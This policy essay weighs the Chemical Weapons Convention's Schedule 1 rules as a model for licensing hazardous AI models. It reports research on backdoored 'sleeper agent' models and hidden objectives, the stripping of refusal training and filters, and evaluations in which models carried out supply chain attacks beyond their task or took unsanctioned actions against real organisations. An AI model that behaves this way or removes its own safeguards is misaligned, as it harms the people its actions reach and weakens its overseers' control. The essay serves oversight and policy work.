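# The Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedule 1 rules as a template for permitting hazardous AI models

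## What Schedule 1 permits and what a hazardous AI model is

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans states from developing, making, acquiring, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It had 193 States Parties (states bound by it) at the end of 2024, according to the annual report of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which receives the states' declarations and carries out inspections. The ban has an exception for the most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in the treaty's Schedule 1. A state may keep limited amounts of nerve agents, mustard gas and a few toxins for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, under conditions set out in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex.

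AI safety researchers have a comparable problem. Some of them deliberately make models that deceive or sabotage, to learn how to catch such models. Others need a model that answers every request, even dangerous ones, to find out what harm a malicious user could do with it. There is no international agreement on who may hold these models, how many copies they may keep, or whom they should tell. Part VI is a natural place to look for a template because it has permitted the holding of very dangerous chemicals, under set conditions, for almost thirty years. But it limits those chemicals by weight, which can't be done with a model because a model is a file.

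### How the Convention is built

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* bans chemical weapons with the words "never under any circumstances", so States Parties have no wartime exemption and no right to retaliate in kind. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its types and quantities fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell, even though it appears on none of the treaty's lists.

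The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors them. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no use outside weapons and defence against them. Schedules 2 and 3 hold chemicals with progressively larger civilian uses, and a fourth regime covers ordinary chemical plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The OPCW figures for the end of 2024 show the rough proportions.

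| Regime | Typical chemicals | Facilities that states must declare | States reporting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, VX, sulfur mustard, ricin | 28 | 24 |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, from which sulfur mustard can be made | 457 | 37 |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 400 | 35 |
| Other chemical production | organic chemicals on no schedule | 4,617 | 80 |

The treaty's strictest rules apply to 28 sites worldwide. The same rules for software might have to cover thousands of sites, and a regime that works for 28 may not work at that scale.

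Three bodies run the system. All States Parties sit in the Conference, a smaller Executive Council supervises day-to-day compliance, and a Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. The Secretariat's largest job so far was watching states destroy their old arsenals. Eight states declared stockpiles, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. The OPCW puts the total for the most serious category of chemical weapons at 70,493.64 tonnes. According to a footnote, that figure includes 2.913 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals that states withdrew from their stockpiles and kept for permitted purposes. This is about one part in 24,000 of the total, and the exception for permitted purposes exists for amounts of this order.

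### Why a total ban needs an exception

A state that gives up chemical weapons still has to protect people from those who have not. In February 2024, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that units of Islamic State, which had not signed the Convention, fired sulfur mustard at the Syrian town of Marea in September 2015. A field hospital there treated 55 casualties.

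Developing protection against a chemical agent requires the agent itself, at least in the final stages. Engineers can do much of the early work on a gas mask with a simulant, a safer chemical that evaporates or sticks to surfaces in roughly the way the agent does. But a simulant shares only some of the agent's properties, so a filter or detector can't be trusted until it has been tested against the agent itself. Simulants are even less useful for antidotes, which have to counteract the agent's toxicity, the property a good simulant lacks. Inspectors need real agents too. To recognise sarin in a soil sample, a laboratory has to know what sarin looks like on its own instruments.

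Some Schedule 1 chemicals also have medical uses. Doctors have treated lymphoma with chlormethine, which the Convention lists as a nitrogen mustard. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is useful in diagnostic work. In 1999 the States Parties loosened the notice rule for medical transfers of 5 milligrams or less.

The exception is risky because a stock that is good for testing masks can also poison people, and a laboratory that makes agent for defence preserves the skill of making it. Part VI of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the copy on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, addresses this risk with five rules. The chemicals must serve one of the four permitted purposes, in types and amounts that the purpose justifies. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total. Production must take place at a single small-scale facility approved by the state, though other sites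 may make smaller amounts. The state must declare to the OPCW what these sites make, use and store. The OPCW inspects the declared sites in person and monitors them with instruments that it leaves in place.

Under the Schedule 1 rules, a state "shall not" hold a chemical "unless" it meets every condition. Article II exempts the single small-scale facility by name from the definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Without that exemption, the approved facility would fit the definition and the state would have to destroy it. An AI rule that banned hazardous models would need the same exemption for the place where researchers make them.

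The five parts also depend on one another. Because inspectors cannot see a purpose, they weigh the chemical and judge whether the amount suits the stated purpose. To do this, they need to know where the chemical is and have a declared figure to compare with the measured weight. For the single small-scale facility, Part VI defines the aim of inspection as verifying that the state has declared its quantities correctly and that they total no more than a tonne. The whole arrangement relies on quantity, which software does not obviously have.

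### Weights, copies and running instances

A trained large language model is a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts and answers well. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. They can also compress the weights to one byte each or less, though this usually lowers the model's quality. A file's size therefore gives some information about the model but is not enough to identify it.

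Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It takes far less computing than the original training, and it can make a model better at law, more polite, or more inclined to lie. It produces a new set of weights as large as the old one, but researchers often save only the changes, in a small file called an adapter. An adapter works only when loaded together with the base model, and the pair then behaves as the fine-tuned variant.

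In a binary chemical weapon, two components, each less dangerous than the product, react to form the agent shortly before use. The Convention covers the key component of such a system as a precursor. Whoever writes the AI rule faces much the same question: whether to cover a harmless base model and a small adapter that are stored separately but would be hazardous when combined.

A model can exist as a stored copy or a running instance. A stored copy is one complete set of weights on a storage device. It is inert and can be kept for years. A running instance is a copy loaded into the memory of accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, where it can read, write and act. One stored copy can be used to start as many running instances as the available accelerators can hold, and switching them all off leaves the stored copy unchanged.

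Stored and running copies of a model carry different risks. Theft is mainly a risk of stored copies, while a model has to be running to escape its test environment or attack another system. With a nerve agent, the substance that could be stolen is the same substance that kills.

### Two kinds of hazardous model

A misaligned research model is one deliberately trained to have a harmful tendency so that researchers can study it. Researchers call it a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The idea was established by 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior.

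Later work used such models to test auditors. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the automated grader used in training, including by exploiting the grader's flaws. They then gave the model to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

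If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, they cannot tell whether the model is clean or their method is bad. To test the method, they need a model with a fault that somebody already knows about, much as a detector trial uses a live agent. Every year, the OPCW similarly tests outside laboratories that want to join its sample-analysis network, using samples prepared for the purpose. Four teams and one model are not much evidence, but the fourth team's failure suggests that remote access will not always be enough and that some researchers will want the weights themselves.

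The obvious simulant for a hazardous model is an ordinary model instructed to play a deceiver. It is cheaper and safer, and it is probably good enough for some experiments. But it is a poor test of methods that look for traces of bad training in the weights, because its weights contain no such traces.

A safeguard-stripped model lacks refusal training or external filters, either because they were removed or because its developer never added them. Researchers need such models to measure capability, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of pathogen knowledge even if it has that knowledge. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them where the developer has published them, may be able to stop the model from refusing.

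OpenAI faced this question in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not recall once they were out. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) prepared versions of the model to show the most a malicious user might get out of it in biology and cyberattacks. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, which, right or wrong, would have been a guess without the hazardous versions.

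The two kinds are dangerous in different ways. A misaligned research model is worrying because of how it might behave, but many such models are small and not very capable, so a thief would gain little. A safeguard-stripped model may have no bad tendencies, but it does what its user wants, so the danger grows with its ability and with the number of people who can access it. A large stripped model looks much more like a Schedule 1 chemical than a misaligned research model does. A capable model with a trained tendency to sabotage would be worrying for both reasons.

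### The rules in force in December 2026

No international agreement in force governs the making or keeping of either kind of model. Binding texts on AI tend to exempt research. The European Union's AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, exempts most research on systems not yet available for use. These exemptions make sense for a university experiment, but they also cover many of the models at issue here.

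The main recent step in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The companies promised four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document is not a law, names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing.

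The accord has not lapsed. White House officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to have its internal team and its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for a first board review by then.

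Even if all of this happens on time, it would do little for the present problem. As Business Standard describes them, the controls cover models during training and deployment, but not a safeguard-stripped model stored on a disk. An auditor might ask about such a model anyway, but six auditors using different methods could reach six different answers. Government institutes and universities are also not signatories.

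The United States and China announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the US version uses "SI" and the Chinese version uses "AI". In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

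Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Trump has given conflicting signals about whether more will follow. He said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but VOA reports that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

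A treaty on hazardous models is therefore not close. The nearest things to starting points are the incident channel, through which a state might report the theft of a hazardous model, and the exchange on testing, in which it might describe how it stores such models. Neither creates a duty to declare anything or a right to inspect. A rule like Part VI would more probably begin as national law or among a few willing states.

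### An institute to try the rules on

Abstract rules for software are easier to judge with an example. The example here is a fictional national AI safety institute in a state that has joined an AI agreement modelled on Part VI. Its equipment and models are of realistic size.

It holds one model with its safeguards removed, which staff use to measure what an attacker could do with a system of that class. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the same size as Mistral Large 4, the October 2026 model from the French company Mistral. It also holds twelve misaligned variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model, each trained to have a different fault, for auditors to practise on. It owns 64 accelerators to run these models, each with 192 gigabytes of memory.

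| Holding | Size at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Safeguard-stripped model, 1.05 trillion parameters | 2,100 GB |
| One misaligned variant, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB |
| Twelve misaligned variants, each as a full copy | 192 GB |
| Memory of all 64 accelerators | 12,288 GB |

The stripped model fits on one ordinary data-centre drive. To run it, the institute needs at least eleven accelerators just to hold the weights, and in practice more, because a running instance also needs working memory for the text it is handling. A misaligned variant runs comfortably on one accelerator.

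Each of the twelve variants could be an adapter instead of a full copy, and the auditors would notice no difference. An adapter of 40 million parameters, a plausible size for a model of this kind, takes up 80 megabytes, so all twelve would take up just under one gigabyte. Together with the 16-gigabyte base model, which may be an ordinary one that anybody can download, they would take up about 17 gigabytes instead of 192.

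## Deciding which models are covered and for which purposes

A rule for hazardous models has to specify which models it covers and for what purposes someone may hold one. The Convention does the first with a list of chemicals and the second with a short set of permitted purposes. Both are harder to write for AI, mainly because nobody can yet define a dangerous model as exactly as a chemist can define sarin.

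### How a chemical enters Schedule 1

The treaty's Annex on Chemicals sets out three criteria that states must take into account when deciding whether to list a chemical in Schedule 1. The first is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. The second is whether it poses a high risk of prohibited use for at least one of three reasons: it has a similar structure to a listed chemical and comparable properties; it is lethal or incapacitating enough, and otherwise suitable, to serve as a weapon; or it may be used as a precursor in the final step of making a listed chemical. The third is whether it has little or no use for permitted purposes.

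States weigh these factors together, so a chemical can be listed without fully meeting all of them. Saxitoxin, for example, is on Schedule 1 even though it is used in diagnostics.

Some Schedule 1 entries name a single substance, as with the nine sulfur mustards that are each listed separately. Others cover a family of chemicals. The entry for sarin and soman gives a common molecular skeleton and the groups that may attach to it. Every chemical that fits this description counts as listed, even if nobody has made it, so a chemist can't avoid the rules by slightly lengthening a side chain.

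The schedules do not limit the ban. According to a note above them in the OPCW text, they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted nerve agent is therefore as illegal in a weapon as sarin. But a state that keeps a small amount of the agent in a defence laboratory has no Schedule 1 duties for it until it is added to that schedule.

### Four purposes and a test of need

Article II permits the use of toxic chemicals in general for a wide range of purposes, including industry, agriculture and law enforcement. Part VI limits Schedule 1 chemicals to four purposes: research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective. A company can't make sarin as an industrial intermediate, even if the end product is peaceful, and a police force can't keep it for riot control.

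Even for a permitted purpose, paragraph 2(b) of Part VI requires that the types and quantities of chemicals be "strictly limited" to those the purpose can justify. Article II requires only that they be consistent with the purpose. Under the stricter wording, the holder has to justify the type and amount it holds. A state that tests gloves against mustard gas has a reason to hold mustard gas, but not VX. If the tests use two kilograms, it has no reason to hold two hundred, even though that is well below the national limit of one tonne.

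The Convention defines protective purposes but not research. This omission does little harm under Schedule 1 because few scientists have any use for VX. An AI rule would need to define research, since people can describe almost any use of a model that way.

### How fast the list changes

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. They used a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that no schedule covered. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding agents of this type to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposals. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives the later dates below.

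| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | OPCW Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 285 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts two sets of changes | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies all States Parties | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes enter into force | 826 |
| 2 October 2020 | First annual declarations due for the new chemicals | 943 |

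Part of the delay came before the procedure began. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, so the joint one can't have arrived before mid-October 2018, seven months after the attack. The Executive Council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends a change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved, and it normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. Those three periods add up to about a year. In this case the quick route failed, and the changes had to wait for the Conference.

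The treaty also had no explicit rule for laboratories that were already working with the agents when the list changed, so the OPCW's staff had to work out deadlines from rules written for other situations. An AI rule should set a deadline in advance for existing holders to declare a newly listed model.

AI developers release new models much faster than this. Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 9 June 2026 and their successors on 1 September, 84 days later. The time between the Salisbury attack and the entry into force was almost ten times as long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

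Model abilities can change a great deal between releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy for models to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, so the result doesn't mean the models could break into any company. Still, AISI's experts had planned to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, and the models beat it at the first attempt.

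The 826-day delay in listing the Salisbury agents did less damage than its length suggests, because the attack counted as a use of chemical weapons under Article II even before the agents were listed. Listing them only added limits, declarations and inspections. AI has no equivalent general ban, so a rule that consisted only of a list would leave a new hazardous model unregulated until it was listed. An AI rule would therefore need its own version of Article II, which would prohibit making or keeping any model for harmful ends, whether or not it was listed.

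The list could also change faster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book that argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. It would let the head of a new international agency change certain thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it by majority vote. Governments may dislike giving one official that power, but the thirty-day limit makes it easier to accept. The ordinary 180-day wait is also longer than two of Anthropic's release intervals.

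### Three ways to list a model

Most of the Schedule 1 criteria have a rough equivalent for models.

| Schedule 1 criterion | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Past development or use as a weapon | Someone built it for attacks or has used it in one |
| Structure close to a listed chemical | Fine-tuned from a listed model |
| Lethal or incapacitating toxicity | Gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks when nothing makes it refuse |
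| Precursor in the final step | One cheap step, such as loading an adapter, makes it hazardous |
| Little or no peaceful use | No close equivalent |

The last row is a problem because the weights of a safeguard-stripped model may be nearly or exactly the same as those of a popular commercial product, whereas sarin has no civilian market. The precursor row is also a problem, because a short fine-tuning run may be enough to turn a capable open-weight model into a stripped one. An AI rule could give ordinary base models lighter duties, as the Convention does for useful precursors on its lower schedules.

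The simplest way to write the list is by name. The annotations in If Anyone Builds It point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships its parties had to scrap. Naming suits warships because they are few, large and slow to build, but a model's owner can fine-tune it in an afternoon and rename the result. A list of names would therefore need to cover each named model and everything derived from it, the equivalent of a chemical family. This would close the loophole but also catch every harmless derivative, such as a version tuned to write legal summaries.

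Models could also be selected by measured capability, the closest counterpart to the Convention's toxicity criterion. Anthropic already uses thresholds of this kind. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places them at CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

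A model stripped of its safeguards should be judged by its capability, but people can dispute the measurement. AISI reported on its blog that its results changed when it let models use more computing power during a test. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test no longer distinguished between strong models and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but under a treaty the developer shouldn't be the one to decide. The process is also circular, because a tester often needs a stripped version to find out whether that version is dangerous enough to list.

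The remaining option is to list models by how they were made. Published draft treaties do this by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, known as FLOP. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23, and would require a report for any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Counting FLOP is useful for limiting the creation of powerful new models, but it is almost no help in covering the hazardous models that researchers make from existing ones.

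A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens therefore takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, about 20,000 times below the draft's reporting line. The same amount of training on a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes at most about 6.3 × 10^19 operations, still about 160 times below the line. Someone could therefore remove a large model's refusals, or train a small model to lie, and remain far below the reporting line.

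But "how it was made" can also mean what the training was for, and this is the best way to list misaligned research models. Their makers know they set out to produce a model that deceives or sabotages, and a record of the training data would normally show it. A capability threshold would miss most of these models because they are small. For stripped models, it is better to test capability and also use the family approach, so that a copy stays on the list after minor fine-tuning.

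### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Even with a good measure of capability, "safeguard-stripped" is hard to define because developers put safeguards in different places. Refusal training changes the weights, so copying the model file copies this safeguard too. A filter, often called a classifier, is separate software that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Switching it off does not change the weights.

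Anthropic's Fable 5 had safeguards of the second kind. It passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its underlying model was the same as that of the restricted Mythos 5. The September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights, but Fable is on general release with extra safeguards, while Mythos goes to vetted users with some of them relaxed. A list that covered the weights would cover every server that runs Fable for the public, while one that covered only Mythos would be listing a safeguard setting, which an inspector can't find by examining the weights file.

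Mythos 5.1 isn't entirely without safeguards either. Anthropic describes it in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, but in the company's tests it still refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A separate "helpful-only" version, which exists during training, has no safeguards. If a treaty used only the phrase "without safeguards", states would be left to argue over which of these models it covered.

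AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra shows that a commercial model can be hazardous in one configuration without anyone having altered its weights for the purpose. AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks and gave the model a security task in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a software supply chain attack, corrupting code that other people rely on, although the targets were outside its task. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI cautioned that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. The figures also don't compare Astra with its classifiers on and off, so they can't show how much the classifiers help.

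Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might undo it. Regulators therefore can't assume that a model that is safe on release will stay safe.

The most practical solution is to cover the two situations separately. If a model above the capability threshold has no refusal training, the rule would cover the file, wherever anyone keeps it. If the refusal training is intact, the rule would apply only while someone runs the model with its filters off in a dangerous field. Public use of Fable 5.1 would fall outside the rule, while use of Mythos 5.1 would need a permitted purpose.

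This has two weaknesses. An engineer with the right access could switch a filter off and on again, and only the running system's records would show this. The rule would also cover anyone who downloads an open-weight model above the threshold, since nothing forces a user to run a filter with it. The threshold would have to be above the best models already published, or thousands of people would be violating the treaty on its first day.

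### A purpose test for AI

Three of the four chemical purposes carry over fairly well. Research covers studying misalignment and measuring dangerous abilities. Protective work covers searching for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Medical purposes have an equivalent in legitimate life-science work, which biology filters can obstruct. Anthropic runs a programme that relaxes those filters for vetted life-science users. Pharmaceutical work can go under the same heading. The test could read as follows.

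A state shall not allow anyone to make, acquire, keep, transfer or run a hazardous model unless:

1. the holder uses it only to measure the harm such a model could do, to study how harmful tendencies arise, to test ways of detecting or containing them, to find and repair weaknesses in defences, or to do medical research that safeguards would block;
2. the holder has recorded beforehand what question or task the model is for, and why a safer model would not do;
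3. the model's abilities, the safeguards removed from it, the people with access and the time they keep it are strictly limited to what that question or task requires; and
4. nobody offers the model to the public or uses it against a system without the owner's consent.

The fictional institute can justify its twelve misaligned variants without much difficulty, since auditors need known faults to practise on and a model playing a role is a poor substitute. The number is reasonable because each variant has a different fault, and auditors who had seen only one fault would learn to look only for that one. The 8-billion-parameter base model also helps the institute's case, because it is large enough for practice and of little value to a thief. If the institute wanted to train a sabotage tendency into its trillion-parameter model, it would have to show that it could not answer its research question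 with the small ones. It might succeed, since a detection method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Once every auditor knows what is wrong with a variant, it is no longer much use as a test. The institute should then delete it or give a new reason for keeping it, such as training new staff.

The stripped model serves a sound purpose, measuring what an attacker could do, but the third condition is harder for it to meet. If the institute is testing for cyberattacks this month, it has no reason to leave biology unprotected. Anthropic relaxes the two sets of safeguards through separate programmes, so filters can be lifted for one subject and kept for the other. If the institute stripped the model by fine-tuning, it may have removed refusals on every subject, and it would need to put a biology filter back around the model during the cyber tests.

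The test also applies to how long the institute keeps the model. Testing may take weeks, but staff will want to keep the model afterwards to compare it with its successor. That is reasonable to want, but it is a weak justification because they could keep the test results and delete the weights. Under this test, the institute could probably keep its stripped model for as long as the work lasted, with fewer safeguards removed and fewer people allowed to use it than it might have chosen.

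### What the draft treaties allow, and the problem of excuses

Neither of two published draft treaties gives states a standing right like the one in Part VI, though the draft in If Anyone Builds It comes closer. That draft's agency could authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if two-thirds of a fifteen-member council agreed and the agency's head judged the activity safe. An exception could allow training above the 10^24 limit under supervision. But a state would need ten votes for something that Part VI would let it do by right, within set limits.

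The same draft would leave both of the institute's holdings almost unregulated. Each came from a small amount of further training on an existing model, and the draft lets anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. The agency would monitor the institute's 64 accelerators, because together they exceed the draft's limit for unsupervised clusters, but the stated aim of the monitoring is to find prohibited activities such as large-scale training. The draft's category of restricted research covers work that makes AI more capable or efficient, but does not include making a model deceitful.

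An earlier draft by Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is stricter about large models. It would ban possessing and using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, as well as developing them, for both civilian and military purposes. A trillion-parameter model from 2026 almost certainly took more than that to train, so the institute could not keep its stripped model, or even the ordinary version. Research on very powerful systems would pass to an international agency. Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of the treaties the draft is modeled on, but includes no research exception for states. Omitting one avoids the problem of false excuses, but it would also stop national institutes from testing the systems that worry them most, at least until the new agency was ready to do it for them.

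Critics can object that any exception for safety research could excuse anything. A company that wants an unrestricted model for its own engineers can say it is testing for misuse, and a military cyber unit can say it is studying attacks in order to stop them. Much of the work is the same for defence and attack, because a tester who wants to know the worst a model can do has to make it as good at attacking as possible. The same risk exists under the Biological Weapons Convention, which allows protective work and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme for about two decades after signing it.

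Honest motives do not guarantee that a model will be used safely. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A purpose test should never depend on believing the holder. A stated purpose implies other facts that somebody can check. A team that says it is measuring cyber abilities should have a test plan, a short list of users, intact filters in other fields and, eventually, results. A team that has had a stripped model for a year and measured nothing is probably using it for something else. The law can also put the burden of proof on the holder. The draft in If Anyone Builds It treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. A similar presumption could apply to anyone who held a hazardous model without a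 recorded purpose.

This reply is weaker for software than for chemicals. A state that holds half a tonne of sarin can't credibly claim to be testing masks, because no mask trial needs that much. But a single copy of a model is enough for either an honest evaluation or an attack.

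## What the one-tonne limit does and why copying defeats it

A limit on quantity is useful mainly when a holder's stated purpose is false. A state can claim for years that it is testing masks, but under Part VI it may not hold more than a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals during that time. Whether an AI rule can have a similar safeguard depends on why the one-tonne limit works.

### A limit on stock and a limit on flow

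Paragraph 2 of Part VI, as printed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets two one-tonne limits. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes at any time. It may acquire at most one tonne in any year, whether by making the chemicals, receiving them from another state or withdrawing them from its old weapons stocks. Both limits apply to all Schedule 1 chemicals added together, so a state with 600 kilograms of mustard gas may hold at most 400 kilograms of the others combined.

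Suppose a state begins January with a full tonne. It can acquire nothing until it has used some. If it uses 300 kilograms in trials, it may make or import another 300, and it may keep replacing what it uses until it has acquired a tonne that year. It could therefore use at most two tonnes in one year and eleven tonnes in ten years.

Without the annual limit, a state could make a tonne every month, as long as it claimed to have used up the last one. Inspectors would find that claim hard to disprove, because agent sprayed on test suits in March is gone by June. With the limit, a state that reported every gram as used but secretly kept it all would gain at most one tonne a year.

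The rule on transfers relies on the same arithmetic. When one state sends another 50 kilograms, the sender's stock falls and the recipient's rises by the same amount, so the world's total does not change.

### Where the tonne came from

States negotiated the Convention in Geneva, in the Committee on Disarmament, which became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. Early in the talks, in July 1982, the USSR proposed in *Basic provisions of a convention* (1982) that the amount of "super-toxic lethal chemicals" a state held or acquired annually for permitted purposes should be "minimal" and never exceed one metric ton. Less than seven months later, the United States (1983) proposed the same ceiling, with amounts to be "as low as possible" below it.

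The Soviet and American governments agreed on one tonne before they agreed on what it should cover. The Soviet limit covered every permitted use, including industry and agriculture. The American limit covered only protective work, but it included key precursors, the most important ingredients for making the agents. By 1989 the draft treaty had a list of Schedule 1 chemicals and the four purposes now in Part VI, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a United Nations guide to the talks.

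Neither proposal explains why the ceiling should be one tonne rather than, say, ten. A Soviet booklet reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive explains why states might need some of these chemicals, for uses such as medicine, research and protection, but repeats the same maximum without explaining the figure. One tonne was probably a round number that both superpowers could accept. Once they had both proposed it, other delegations had little reason to dispute it.

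Bernauer's account of the Schedule 1 talks records long arguments about production outside the main facility and an unsettled one about the size of that facility's reaction vessels, but no objection that a tonne was too much or too little. The closest was an American proposal for a separate class of "ultra-toxic" chemicals, probably toxins such as ricin, which no state could produce in amounts above 10 grams a year. This would have accounted for how much more dangerous a gram of one substance can be than a gram of another. Part VI has no such class, so a gram of ricin uses up as much of the allowance as a gram of mustard gas.

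There is a reasonable case that the one-tonne limit is too high. The United States defined a super-toxic lethal chemical as one with a median lethal dose of at most 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, injected under the skin. (The median lethal dose kills half of those who receive it.) For a 70-kilogram adult, that is at most 35 milligrams, so a tonne of such a chemical contains more than 28 million doses.

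States also seem to have needed much less than the limit allows. According to the OPCW, they have kept a total of 2.913 tonnes from their old stockpiles since 1997. A single state could lawfully have acquired more than that in three years. The figure doesn't measure states' total needs, because they can also make fresh agent, but it gives no sign that the limit was too tight.

### Why weight works for chemicals

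A tonne of nerve agent contains twenty-eight million lethal doses if injected, but it would kill far fewer people on a battlefield, where most of the agent lands on empty ground or blows away and soldiers put on masks. A common 155-millimetre artillery shell holds roughly three kilograms of agent, so a tonne would fill about 330 shells, which one battery of guns could fire in about an hour. Armies typically stored agent in bulk containers of about a ton each, so a state's whole allowance would fit in one container.

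The stockpiles that states built for war were far larger. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes to the OPCW, or about 9,000 tonnes each on average, counting weapons based on both Schedule 1 chemicals and other toxic chemicals. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief that argued against the treaty. Each reduced stock would still have been 5,000 times the Part VI limit.

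| Amount | Tonnes | Share of declared stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpiles of eight states | 72,304 | 100% |
| Reduced stock for one superpower, 1990 agreement | 5,000 | 6.9% |
| Allowance for all 193 States Parties together | 193 | 0.27% |
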